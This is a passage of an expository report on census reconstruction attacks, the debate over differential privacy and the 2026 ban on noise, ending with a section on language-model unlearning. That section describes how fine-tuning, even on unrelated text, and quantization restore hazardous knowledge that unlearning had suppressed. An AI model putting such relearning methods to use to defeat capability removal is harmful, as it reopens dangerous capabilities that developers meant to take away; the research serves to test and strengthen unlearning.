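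With the better list, the attack linked 2.4 million of these people to a record and got race and Hispanic origin right for 95% of them. That is 2.3 million people, under 1% of the population. Always guessing the most common combination was right for 2.5%, and guessing combinations in proportion to their frequency was right for 20%. The paper's abstract overstates the result by applying the 95% to all 3.4 million. The attack could not link the other 0.9 million because the swapped file had no matching record for them, so swapping protected more than a quarter of the group. The commercial list produced only 587,000 links in this group, but 95% of those were right too.

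### Whether the matches were luck

In court in 2021, the Bureau reported that 46.48% of the reconstructed records matched a real record on block, sex, exact age, race and ethnicity. In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) estimated how many matches would happen by chance. They filled 10,000 simulated blocks with random people, then drew random combinations of age and sex and found a match in the blocks 52.6% of the time. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity in their block is correct in 77.8% of cases. Multiplying the two figures gives 40.9%, not far below the Bureau's 46.48%.

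In *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*, Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023) replied that this simulation counts matches wrongly. In the Bureau's comparison, each real person can match only one record. In the simulation, an attacker who guesses "woman aged 50" ten times gets ten matches from a block with one such woman. An attacker who made only that guess would score about 57%, even though women of 50 were less than 1% of the population. Most of the group worked for the Bureau, but they are right on this point, and the 40.9% is not a fair estimate of the match rate expected by chance under the Bureau's rules.

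Small blocks are a better test because chance matches are rare there. In blocks with fewer than ten people, the early version of the attack matched just over 20% of records, while random guesses got age and sex right only 2.6% of the time. Ruggles and Van Riper attribute the 20% to the chance of guessing the right year within a five-year age group. That is plausible, but it means the tables had already revealed the age group. When ages were compared by age group, the final version matched 74% of original responses in these blocks, the same share as the swapped file, so nearly all of the remaining error there came from swapping.

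Ruggles and Van Riper had a stronger argument against using overall match rates as evidence. In one Bureau experiment, swapping half of all households lowered the match rate only from 44.6% to 42.7%. A rate that changes so little can't be a good measure of how much the data reveal. The later results for people who differ from their neighbours don't have this weakness.

They also argued that an intruder couldn't tell which reconstructed records were true, and Ruggles later wrote that a private investigator would give up after realising that most were wrong. But in blocks with only one possible reconstruction, an intruder can be certain of what the swapped file contained, with ages given only in groups. Swapping still leaves some doubt about whether a record belongs to a particular person. To find out how often records are matched to the right person, an outsider would need some true answers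 to check against, perhaps from a small survey, although the Bureau has now published the success rates itself.

### Many solutions, or a simple lookup

Muralidhar (2022) argues in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that the tables allow a practically infinite number of reconstructions, each giving the records different identities, and that the Bureau's results came from only one.

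But the number of solutions is a poor measure of how much they differ. Twenty adults in five-year age groups could have 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, combinations of exact ages. The block tables alone don't determine which combination is correct, but every combination gives the same age groups, and the races may be the same in all of them too. An attacker who already has a list of names and ages needs only the races. Jarmin and colleagues also object that Muralidhar tested a single tract, left out important tables and chose an unrepresentative block. Muralidhar's objection fails in the 70% of blocks where the solution variability is zero, but it has some force in the others, where an attacker could attach the wrong race to a name.

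In a 2023 paper, Muralidhar and Josep Domingo-Ferrer argued that reconstructing records is different from identifying people. That is true, which is why Abowd and colleagues added the second stage of the attack. But according to Jarmin and colleagues, part of the argument relied on cell suppression to prevent identification, and the 2010 tables didn't use it.

Muralidhar and Ruggles (2024), in *Escalation of Commitment*, make nearly the opposite criticism. They say that for over 90% of the population, reconstruction is little more than looking up values in the tables, so the Bureau was wrong to blame advances in technology and algorithms for the threat. The Alabama block supports them, since a patient reader could solve it by hand. This weakens the Bureau's explanation of why it had to change its methods when it did, but it doesn't make the tables any safer. Abowd and colleagues find the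 simplicity more worrying, because more people could carry out the attack.

According to Abowd and colleagues, only 44% of people had a combination of sex and age that nobody else in their block shared, so many links between a name and a record were arbitrary choices among neighbours. This is a good reason to distrust the count of 208 million correct links made with the better list, but it doesn't apply to the 3.4 million, who were all unique. The commercial list was just as accurate for this group and came from outside the census, so it avoids the possible circularity of the better list, which the team took from the census before checking the results against the census.

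When several solutions fit the published statistics, an attacker may still be able to identify which records are likely to be real. In 2023, Travis Dick, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues developed a method that produces many reconstructions from random starting points and ranks records by how often they recur. The top-ranked records were usually real, and the method did better than guesses based only on the wider population. An attacker could therefore try those records first, but without the proof that a single solution provides. Penn Engineering's *U.S. Census Data Vulnerable to Attack Without Enhanced Privacy Measures* summarizes this research.

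*An Examination of the Alleged Privacy Threats of Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction* (2023) reports a test of the method on rare records, which are the most likely to identify somebody. Of the combinations of characteristics that appeared only once in the reconstructions, almost none appeared exactly once in the real data. The same was true of combinations that appeared up to two or three times. But a ranking by frequency already puts such records near the bottom, so the test provides little evidence about the records ranked as reliable. Common records near the top may be correct without identifying anybody.

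### Whether guessing race is a disclosure

Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, tried a much simpler way to infer people's race and ethnicity. He guessed that each person had the most common combination in their block, using 2010 data that the Bureau had protected with its new method for 2020. The guesses covered 98% of people and were right 75% of the time. The Bureau's attack reached the same accuracy for only 85% of people, and it required knowing their age and sex as well as their address. For 11% of people, Francis could be almost certain, because everyone in their block appeared to have the same race and ethnicity.

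Because the Bureau intends readers to learn what a neighbourhood is like, Francis argues that its measure of privacy must be wrong, rather than that the new method failed. He also argues that there was no compelling evidence that the Bureau needed the new method. Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues had made a similar prediction in 2021, with people's names as additional data. As Francis reports, they found that the Bureau's new noise did not make the predictions any worse.

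Jarmin and colleagues answer that an agency has to protect whatever in a person's data differs from what others would predict. Guessing the most common combination is always wrong for anyone who doesn't have it, however accurate it is on average. They add that swapping and imputation (filling in missing responses) made some blocks look more uniform than they were.

Francis was right about the overall figures available at the time, and the later paper by Abowd and colleagues confirms that simple guesses do about as well across the whole population. His result doesn't hold for the 3.4 million people for whom the same guess was right only 2.5% of the time. He also limits his argument to race and ethnicity and leaves open whether better attacks exist.

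### How much harm the tables could do

*It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of privacy in the US census, finds no documented case of anyone outside the Bureau using decennial census data to reveal a particular person's answers. Ruggles and Van Riper add that the census asks for little sensitive information and that much of it is available in voter lists and property records, so an intruder would have no reason to go to the trouble.

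The lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety. Jarmin and colleagues note that someone who exploits a breach has no reason to announce it, and that the Bureau generally doesn't confirm suspected ones. They also mention a state demographer who said turning earlier census tables into a file of records had been possible and "just a pain in the neck".

The critics have a better case on sensitivity. Abowd and colleagues say that similar attacks could reveal a same-sex marriage, an adopted child, or a household with more people than its lease allows. They describe how to add household relationships to their equations, but they didn't do this. Muralidhar and Ruggles reply that the block tables don't break down relationships by sex, age and race together, so most cases would probably have many solutions. Nobody will know who is right until someone runs the attack with these tables.

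### The alternatives the Bureau tested

The Bureau could have responded by swapping more households. To test this, Abowd and colleagues swapped either 5% or 50% of households in the original 2010 responses, made new tables and attacked them in the same way. They also attacked a version of the 2010 data protected by the differential privacy system that the Bureau built for 2020. The table below shows the results for the 3.4 million people, using the better list.

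| Protection | People linked to a record | Correct answers | Share of links that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual 2010 tables | 2.42 million | 2.30 million | 95% |
| 5% of households swapped | 3.19 million | 3.11 million | 97% |
| 50% of households swapped | 2.01 million | 1.57 million | 78% |
| 2020 system | 0.67 million | 0.15 million | 22% |

The 5% swap did worse than the actual 2010 method, probably because it chose households without targeting small blocks. Swapping 50% helped, but it still exposed ten times as many people as the 2020 system did and made most statistics far less accurate than that system did. Under the 2020 system, the links were right about as often as guesses made in proportion to each block's population. The comparison is somewhat unfair to swapping, because the team didn't test a higher swap rate with the Bureau's 2010 targeting of unusual households.

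Cell suppression was even less practical. The Bureau had used it in 1980, and when Abowd and colleagues applied similar rules to the 2010 data, they found that the rules would have withheld up to 87.7% of the block tables that states use to redraw voting districts, and 38.7% of the other block tables. States need a count for every block because new districts must have nearly equal populations and nobody knows in advance where the boundaries will run. This was one of the main reasons the Bureau switched to swapping for the 1990 census. Even with so many tables missing, the protection would have been incomplete, because the 1980 rules did not include complementary cell suppression.

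## Differential privacy and its use and prohibition at the Census Bureau

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry and colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006, three years after Dinur and Nissim showed that answering too many questions about a database too accurately reveals its records. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect what an agency publishes, whatever an attacker already knows. The US Census Bureau used it to protect its 2020 census. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce, the Bureau's parent department, banned the method.

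### What the guarantee promises

Let M be any procedure that turns confidential data into published figures using some randomness, such as counting people and adding noise. Let x and x′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set E of possible results,

P(M(x) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) ∈ E) + δ.

Here e is about 2.718, and the agency chooses ε (epsilon) and δ (delta). If δ is zero, no result is more than e^ε times as likely with someone's real answers as with invented ones in their place. δ is an allowance for exceeding that limit, and it has to be tiny. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) points out that an agency that picked one of its N records at random and published it in full would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/N.

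Suppose δ is zero and an attacker who knows every record but one is weighing two possible values for the last. The published figures can multiply the odds between those values by at most e^ε. An attacker who starts with less knowledge may learn much more from the tables, but could have learned nearly all of it without that person's record. Differential privacy therefore doesn't prevent guesses like the earlier one that an elderly neighbour probably owns her home. Bailie, Gong and Meng (2026), in *A refreshment stirred, not shaken*, argue that all privacy protection is relative in this way, because an agency can limit only what it adds to information available elsewhere.

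### One noisy count

In the village table from the cell suppression example, five people aged 40 to 64 in the north village received a disability benefit. Suppose an attacker knows about four of them and wants to find out whether Ruth is the fifth. The agency adds a random whole number to the count. The number is 0 with probability 1/3, and each step away from 0 halves the probability, so +1 and −1 each have probability 1/6, and +2 and −2 each have probability 1/12.

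| Published count | Probability if Ruth receives the benefit (true count 5) | Probability if she doesn't (true count 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| 7 | 1/12 | 1/24 |

In every row, one probability is twice the other. The same is true of every count not shown, so e^ε = 2 and ε is about 0.69. An attacker who began with even odds can become at most two-thirds sure about Ruth, one way or the other. The published count is within one of the truth two-thirds of the time, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2. The same noise would protect Ruth in a count of 50,000 people, because she would still change the count by only one. In a count that large, the noise would be too small to notice.

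### Later processing, repeated releases and groups

No later use of the published figures can weaken the guarantee. Any calculation on them, with any computer and any outside data, draws on the confidential records only through the output of M, and the limit already covers every set of outputs. Cell suppression lacks this protection. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues note that an outside figure can let someone work out many of the suppressed cells, even if it comes to light years later.

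Privacy losses add up over releases. If an agency makes two releases from the same data, with parameters (ε₁, δ₁) and (ε₂, δ₂), the two together satisfy the definition with ε₁ + ε₂ and δ₁ + δ₂. If the agency published the village count ten times with fresh noise, the limit on how much the odds could shift would rise from a factor of 2 to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A shift that large is enough to make an attacker 99.9% sure about Ruth, but it would require all ten results to point the same way. If Ruth does receive the benefit, each result has a two-thirds chance of pointing the right way, so the odds would typically shift by a factor of about 10. Simple addition therefore gives a safe but pessimistic limit, and there are more exact ways to calculate the total loss.

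The third property concerns groups. If two datasets differ in k records instead of one, then for ε above zero

P(M(x) ∈ E) ≤ e^(kε) × P(M(x′) ∈ E) + δ × (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

To see why, change the records one at a time. Each change multiplies the limit by e^ε and adds another δ, and the later changes multiply the δs too, which gives δ × (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε)). The fraction in the formula is the sum of that series. (If ε is zero, the sum is simply kδ.)

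For a family of five and ε = 0.69, the factor is 32 instead of 2, and δ grows 31-fold. For 1,000 people, even a very strict ε of 0.01 gives a factor of about 22,000 and multiplies δ by about 2.2 million. An agency can therefore guarantee that almost nothing about one person will leak, yet offer practically no guarantee for a fact that a thousand people share. The same applies to a skill that a language model learned from thousands of documents.

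### How the 2020 system worked

The Bureau called its program the TopDown Algorithm. For the redistricting data, which states use to redraw voting districts, the program sorted people into 2,016 types by race, Hispanic origin, voting age and kind of residence. With about 8 million census blocks, the full table had more than 16 billion cells for 331 million people, so most cells were empty.

The program took counts at every level, from the nation through states, counties and tracts down to blocks, and added independent random noise to each, so the noisy counts contradicted one another. To resolve the contradictions, it started at the top and looked for a national table of whole, non-negative numbers as close as possible to the noisy national counts. It then divided that table among the states, staying as close as it could to their noisy counts, and continued down to the blocks. Finally, it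 wrote one artificial record for each person, and the Bureau made the published tables from these records.

The Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance for the 2020 Census* (2021), a handbook for users of the data, illustrates the last steps with an invented group of five blocks. Each entry below gives the number of children, the number of adults and the total.

| Block | True counts | After noise | After adjustment |
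|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25, 75, 100 | 25, 71, 102 | 27, 71, 98 |
| 2 | 20, 70, 90 | 17, 72, 93 | 19, 72, 91 |
| 3 | 10, 40, 50 | 12, 37, 48 | 12, 37, 49 |
| 4 | 1, 9, 10 | −1, 10, 11 | 0, 11, 11 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 4, 3 | 1, 4, 5 |

With the noise added, block 4 has −1 children and block 5 has more adults than people. The five block totals add up to 257, but the program had already set the group's total at 254 (the true total was 253), so it had to subtract three people.

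Adjustments like these would not weaken the guarantee if they used only noisy figures. But the Bureau kept some figures exact: the population of each state, the number of housing units in each block, and the number of occupied prisons, nursing homes, dormitories and similar facilities in each block. These came from the confidential data, and the program forced its results to agree with them. According to the handbook, the formal guarantee doesn't cover whatever an attacker infers from the exact figures. *Census TopDown* (2022), a study of the effects on redistricting, describes the system's overall privacy guarantees as "poorly understood".

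### The budget and its critics

The Bureau kept its accounts in a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy, which suits bell-shaped noise and has a single parameter, ρ (rho). The ρ of each measurement adds up to a total, known as the privacy-loss budget, and the Bureau set this at 2.63 for the redistricting data. A standard formula converts it into the more familiar terms. With δ at one in ten billion,

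ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ)) = 2.63 + 2√(2.63 × 23.03) ≈ 18.2.

An epsilon of 18.2 is far too large for anyone who wants a strong proof of privacy, since e^18.2 is about 80 million. An attacker who thought a fact about a person had a one-in-a-million chance of being true could become almost certain of it without exceeding the limit. Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, defends the system but concedes that the Bureau chose its parameters to get the most useful data at an acceptable level of protection, not to give "rock-solid provable guarantees".

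The 80 million figure describes a very unlikely extreme. If we treat the noise as ordinary bell-shaped noise and leave aside the exact figures, an attacker who knew everyone else's record and had to choose between two equally likely values for the last one would be right at most about 87% of the time, which is still a weak guarantee. In practice the system did much better against the Bureau's own reconstruction attack, which got only 22% of its links right for the most exposed people. But this result comes from one known attack, and differential privacy was supposed to free agencies from relying on such tests.

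Many users had the opposite complaint, that the figures for small areas were too inaccurate. An error of five people is as likely in a place with 100 residents as in one with 100,000. The Bureau counted 392,921 blocks, 4.8% of the total, where the published tables show people living in households but no occupied homes, and another 101,127 where they show only residents under 18. These oddities nearly disappear in larger areas, and the Bureau advises users to combine blocks before drawing conclusions.

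The adjustments also caused a bias in early versions. Raising a count from −1 to 0 adds a person, so if the total is fixed, another count must fall by one. As a result, counts tended to be too high for small populations and too low for large ones. The Bureau says it largely removed this effect by determining total populations first and the details later.

Both complaints arise because the Bureau spread one privacy budget over an enormous number of figures. Lowering ε to about 3 would have made the noise in every measurement roughly five times as large.

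### The order of June 2026

The Bureau had planned to use noise again. Its *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* describes how a working group compared ten ways to protect each block's population count, including cell suppression, rounding, synthetic data and three kinds of swapping. The group chose noise with a formal guarantee. The announcement is now marked as out of date.

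The Department of Commerce's order DAO 216-26, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), was issued and took effect on 4 June 2026. It covers the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Under the order, agencies should preferably protect data by coarsening, which means giving less detail by rounding, merging groups or publishing ranges. They may withhold values only as a last resort, when the law rules out coarsening or coarsening would make a product much less accurate or usable. They may not use noise. The order does not override existing law, so the Census Bureau's legal duty of confidentiality still applies.

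The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, last revised on 17 August, counts record swapping and synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) as banned forms of noise. The Bureau therefore can't return to its 2010 method either. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) reports that, according to officials, the last redistricting file without noise was the 1980 file. That file had less detail on race, no counts of people of voting age, and block figures for only some areas.

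The boundary between permitted and prohibited methods is not entirely clear. Hart (2026) reports in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* that the Bureau may still use synthetic data to fill in missing answers or test code, though not as the final protection for a published product. It may also use probabilistic rounding, except in 2030 census products. Such rounding might turn a 7 into a 5 three times out of five and into a 10 otherwise, which is hard to distinguish from adding −2 or +3 at random.

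For the 2030 census, the Bureau plans to release a demonstration product in mid-2027, based on simulated census responses so that outsiders can compare the protected figures with the originals. Public comments on it will inform decisions in 2028. The American Community Survey, the Bureau's large yearly survey of households, should comply fully by 2029. Products already published will not change, and some employment statistics will keep their noise for now because agreements with about a dozen states require it.

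The order has already delayed the survey's results. On 4 August the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it could not yet give a release date for the one-year figures for 2025 because it was still looking for a way to comply. A month later The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, urged the Secretary of Commerce to help resolve the problem. In mid-September Mark Mather of the Population Reference Bureau wrote, in a forum discussion started by Jarosz (2026), *ACS Data Delay*, that the Census Bureau hoped to publish later in the year but had set no firm date.

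### The arguments for and against the ban

Officials defended the order at a statistics conference in August. They argued that noise damages public trust because it changes published figures in ways that are hard to explain. George Cook, the Bureau's acting director, said that under the order the Bureau would publish "more or less what it's collected". The officials also said that users can see a blank cell or a broad age group and allow for it. This is a reasonable point about single figures, since nobody outside the Bureau can tell how much noise each one contains. Under differential privacy, though, the Bureau could publish its code and the average amount of noise it used, whereas it had to keep the details of swapping secret.

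Hart makes a better argument for leaving the balance to politicians. Choosing ε means deciding how much risk to accept in return for accuracy, though Bureau staff long presented it as a technical matter. Several people in the audience answered that the order does more than set a priority, because it also prescribes which methods statisticians use. Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) criticises the department for allowing no public comment and overriding the agencies' expertise.

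The ban may not make the figures more accurate. APDU, an association of data users, notes in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026) that rounding often causes larger errors than noise. For example, if all final digits are equally common, rounding to the nearest ten gives errors with a standard deviation of about 2.9, compared with 2 for the noise in the village example. Rounding does have the advantage that no error can exceed 5. APDU expects rural areas to lose the most, since 33 counties in Kansas alone have fewer than 4,000 people.

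Some opponents of the prohibition see a political motive. Dwork's post *An American privacy emergency*, which Abowd and five others also signed, quotes the Center for Renewing America, a group founded by the White House budget director. The group objected that differential privacy would make it impossible to establish individuals' citizenship from the census. The order doesn't mention that aim. One reader who replied to the post doubted that noise was harmless and pointed to Kiryas Joel, a Hasidic community in New York State, where the 2020 tables list 17 Native Americans and outsiders can't tell whether any of them exist.

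### What exact totals still reveal

The department can decide that accuracy matters more than detail, but it can't change what follows from a set of exact totals. Dwork and the other signatories show this with two invented towns, North Bend and South Bend, which have one brewery and one bottling company each. To avoid revealing any firm's workforce, the agency publishes only totals that cover two firms. With some made-up numbers, they might look like this:

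| Published total | Employees |
|---|---|
| Both firms in North Bend | 38 |
| Both firms in South Bend | 62 |
| Both breweries | 80 |
| Both bottling companies | 20 |
| The two publicly owned firms (North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottler) | 42 |

Adding the totals for the breweries and the publicly owned firms counts the North Bend brewery twice and each South Bend firm once. Subtracting the South Bend total leaves 80 + 42 − 62 = 60, so the North Bend brewery has 30 employees. The other three figures follow from this.

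Dwork and the others go too far when they conclude that confidentiality requires noise. The linear-programming audit that agencies use for cell suppression would catch this problem, and the agency could then drop the total for publicly owned firms, so that the North Bend brewery could have anything from 18 to 38 employees. But the neighbouring bottling company knows that it has 8 employees itself, and could still work out the number at every other firm. Noise doesn't solve the problem either unless the agency adds enough of it. The noise in the village example is enough to protect one person, but a firm with 30 employees needs the protection of a group. With that noise in each total, the same sum would usually still come within two or three of the true 30.

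Cook said that the Bureau's reading of the confidentiality law had not changed, and that the law forbids publishing anything that would let someone identify people by reconstruction. Each exact total gives an attacker another equation, so the Bureau will have to publish fewer of them or make them much coarser. It will also need a way to judge the combined risk of the 2030 tables and everything else it releases. The privacy-loss budget did this, though only loosely at 2.63, and Hart lists what will replace it among the questions the Bureau had not answered by August.

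## What unlearning methods change in a language model, and what further training brings back

A statistical agency decides what to publish before anyone sees it, but a developer who wants a language model to lose a capability usually starts with a finished model, because training a new one would cost too much. Most unlearning methods therefore change the model's weights with a short extra round of training. Others keep the weights fixed and filter or edit what the model does as it runs, which, as *K-Bench* (2026) notes, may block the output without changing the knowledge. Unlearning by extra training can make a model fail questions it used to answer, but a little further training, sometimes on unrelated text, often makes it answer them again.

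### Three ways to train a model to forget

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Ordinary training raises the probability of the tokens that actually come next in the training text. Gradient ascent does the opposite on the forget set F. As Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUDA*, set it out, the method in effect minimises

L = average over F of Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

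where xₜ is the token at position t. This penalises any probability that the model still gives to the forget text. It does nothing to protect other text, and because log p can fall without limit, the training never finishes by itself. If it goes on too long, the model produces nonsense on every subject. Developers usually add ordinary training on a retain set, which is text the model should still handle well. This version is known as gradient difference.

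Negative preference optimization (NPO) compares the model with its original self. Let r be the probability the model now gives to a passage divided by the probability it gave originally. NPO minimises

L = (2/β) × average over F of log(1 + r^β),

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. The loss approaches zero as the passage becomes less likely, so it has a floor. The pressure to lower log r further is 2r^β/(1 + r^β). At the start r is 1, and the pressure is 1, the same as in gradient ascent. With β = 1, it has dropped to about 2% of that by the time the passage is a hundred times less likely. This makes NPO gentler on the rest of the model. But the pressure fades once the passage is unlikely, whether or not the information behind it has gone.

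Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations, the numbers that each layer of a model passes to the next. Let a(x) be the activations at a chosen layer for text x, and a₀(x) what they were in the original model. RMU minimises

L = average over F of ‖a(x) − c·u‖² + α × average over the retain set of ‖a(x) − a₀(x)‖².

Here u is a fixed random vector, c sets its length, and α sets the balance between the two terms. On the target text, RMU penalises activations for differing from the random vector, so the later layers receive something close to noise. It penalises any change in activations on the retain set. RMU alters weights in only a few layers and never directly penalises an answer, so whatever the other layers store about the subject can remain.

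Researchers often test these methods on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used RMU on Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. Its score on the cybersecurity questions fell from 57.6% to 28.7%, but its score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, also fell from 65.1% to 52.8%.

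### Facts that cannot teach one another

A score near 25% could mean that the knowledge is gone or that the model no longer uses it. Retraining the model on the forget set doesn't show which, because a model that then answers correctly may have learned the answers again. Feng, Xu and colleagues found in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some standard tests add substantial new information to the model.

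Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids this problem. It starts from a strict definition of removal. For example, unlearning has removed the information about whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949 only if the resulting weights would be the same, apart from chance, had the answer been the other year. In symbols, I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where Y is the answer, U(θ) is the model's weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

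Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by experiment. They collect facts that are useless for guessing one another. For example, knowing the year of the first moon landing doesn't help a model guess when the World Health Organization was founded. They split the facts at random into five sets of 157 questions, make the model unlearn all five, then fine-tune it on four (T) and test it on the fifth (V). As *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* explains, the fine-tuning should make the model try to answer, but it can't restore answers that are gone. If the score on V rises well above chance, the answers were still in the weights.

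Three of their datasets covered things models learn in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions from subjects with little overlap, and WMDP questions chosen to share as little information as possible. The fourth was random birthdays for invented people, which they first had to teach the model. They mostly used Llama 3 8B and tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. They used plain statements for unlearning but multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, so that the result wouldn't depend on one format. The main results include only unlearning that lowered accuracy on retained material by at most 5%.

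For the three pretrained datasets, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached on V after the same retraining. The share of lost accuracy they regained can be lower than 88%, because guessing alone scores 25%. If the original model scored 70% and unlearning took it down to 25%, a recovery to 61.6% (88% of 70%) would restore 36.6 of the 45 lost points, or 81%. By either measure, most of the knowledge had only been suppressed. Even when RMU was strong enough to push accuracy on retained material down to 25%, retraining brought back much of the model's knowledge of dates.

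Two checks with the birthdays support the design. When Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen any of the birthdays and trained it on T, it scored at most 31.2% on V, so the training taught it little or nothing about the birthdays in V. They also hid some birthdays on purpose by teaching them to the first half of a model's layers. They then froze those layers and did the unlearning in the second half, so the information had to still be in the model. Accuracy fell to 35%, and retraining on T brought it back to 83%.

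The main exception also came from the birthdays. In the ordinary version of the test, the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, though RMU still left most of the knowledge recoverable. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds knowledge shallowly, which makes it easier to reverse. If so, the many studies that teach a model invented facts and then delete them may overstate how well unlearning works on knowledge from pretraining.

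The test is also limited as a check on dangerous capabilities, because it needs facts that are independent of one another. Deeb and Roger point out that a skill such as programming is hard to divide into independent parts. Practice on some programming problems helps with others, so their result is strong evidence about memorised facts but only indirect evidence about skills.

### Comparison with a model that never learned

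Researchers can also tell recovery from new learning by giving the retrained reference the same further training as the unlearned model. This is practical when they added the knowledge themselves. In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model on news articles and on emails from the energy company Enron, then tried 19 methods for unlearning the personal details in the emails. Their reference model was fine-tuned only on the news articles. The table shows how often some of the models gave the right details when asked directly, before and after fine-tuning on 50 examples.

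| Model | Asked directly | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 14.5% | 60.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 54.3% |
| NPO | 0.5% | 56.8% |
| RMU | 0.0% | 18.3% |
| Retrained reference | 0.02% | 13.1% |

When asked directly, the three unlearned models perform nearly as poorly as the reference. After fine-tuning, the NPO model is much closer to the model that never unlearned anything. The gradient ascent and RMU models went through the 50 fine-tuning examples ten times and the others three times, so not every row is comparable, but the NPO model and the reference both had three passes. The reference's 13.1% probably reflects good guesses, since many work email addresses follow a pattern. RMU comes close to that figure, but its score on questions about the news fell from about 27 to 8, so some of its resistance to fine-tuning may come from damage to the model.

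Siddiqui et al. (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, found a similar gap in image classifiers. With many different unlearning methods, accuracy on the deleted examples rose again after further training, but it stayed at 50% for a model retrained without those examples.

### Recovery from harmless text

Further training can restore unlearned knowledge even if it contains none of the deleted material. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on general web text brought unlearned models back to about their original accuracy on WMDP biology, in most cases within 100 training steps. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) describes a model that seemed to have become worse at answering questions in general after unlearning a set of news articles. The researchers repaired it by training it on ordinary instruction data, which unintentionally restored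 its knowledge of the articles too, though the data were unlikely to include them.

Researchers call this benign relearning, and at first they mostly attributed it to training on related subject matter. In one early experiment, a model that had unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel reproduced it after training on general descriptions of the characters. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that the form of the text matters more than its subject. They reran an earlier comparison that had favoured related texts, this time giving each text the same number of training steps and recording its best result during training. The advantage of related texts largely disappeared. In the Harry Potter part of the comparison, meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much as text about the novels' subject matter.

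Their main experiment used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. They made a model unlearn everything about ten authors, then trained it further and tested whether it could give those authors' full names. One group of further training texts contained other facts about the same authors, such as their birthplaces. Another asked for the full names of different authors, in almost the same words as the test questions. When the unlearning consisted of 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the other facts brought back none of the deleted names, however long it continued, but training on the similarly worded questions brought them back after a few updates.

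Yoon and colleagues explain this by looking at the individual words. A typical answer is mostly a stock phrase, such as "The full name of the author born in … is", followed by the name. They found that unlearning lowered the probability of the stock phrase more than that of the name. Training on questions about other authors restores the phrase, and the name then follows. To prevent this, they propose rewriting the forget questions in many forms before unlearning. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the rewritten questions, training on similarly worded questions no longer brought back any names. The model also kept more of its knowledge of the other authors.

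This is good evidence about short, formulaic answers that a model learned in fine-tuning, but weaker evidence about scientific knowledge. In the WMDP part of the comparison, the texts closest in subject were also the closest in wording, so that part can't separate the two explanations. Yoon and colleagues also tested the rewriting against the kind of training it was designed to defeat. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a more general theory, in which harmless text restores knowledge if training on it happens to favour answers that contain that knowledge, but it also covers only knowledge gained in fine-tuning.

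The importance of wording doesn't undermine Deeb and Roger's conclusion. Their T and V questions shared a multiple-choice format, which may have helped the answers return, but the format couldn't have supplied the dates in those answers.

### Recovery through rounding

Knowledge can also come back without any training. People often quantize models, storing each weight less precisely to save memory. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* argues that unlearning is vulnerable to quantization because developers keep their changes to the weights small to protect the model's other abilities.

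*QUAIL* (2026) gives the arithmetic for rounding weights to evenly spaced values. With N bits, the gap between values is (w_max − w_min)/2^N, where w_max and w_min are the largest and smallest weights. If weights run from −0.08 to 0.08, the gap at 4 bits is 0.01. If unlearning moved one weight from 0.0312 to 0.0313, both would round to 0.03 and the change would vanish. Rounding here erases the small differences that were hiding a capability, whereas a census agency rounds a table to hide small differences that could expose someone.

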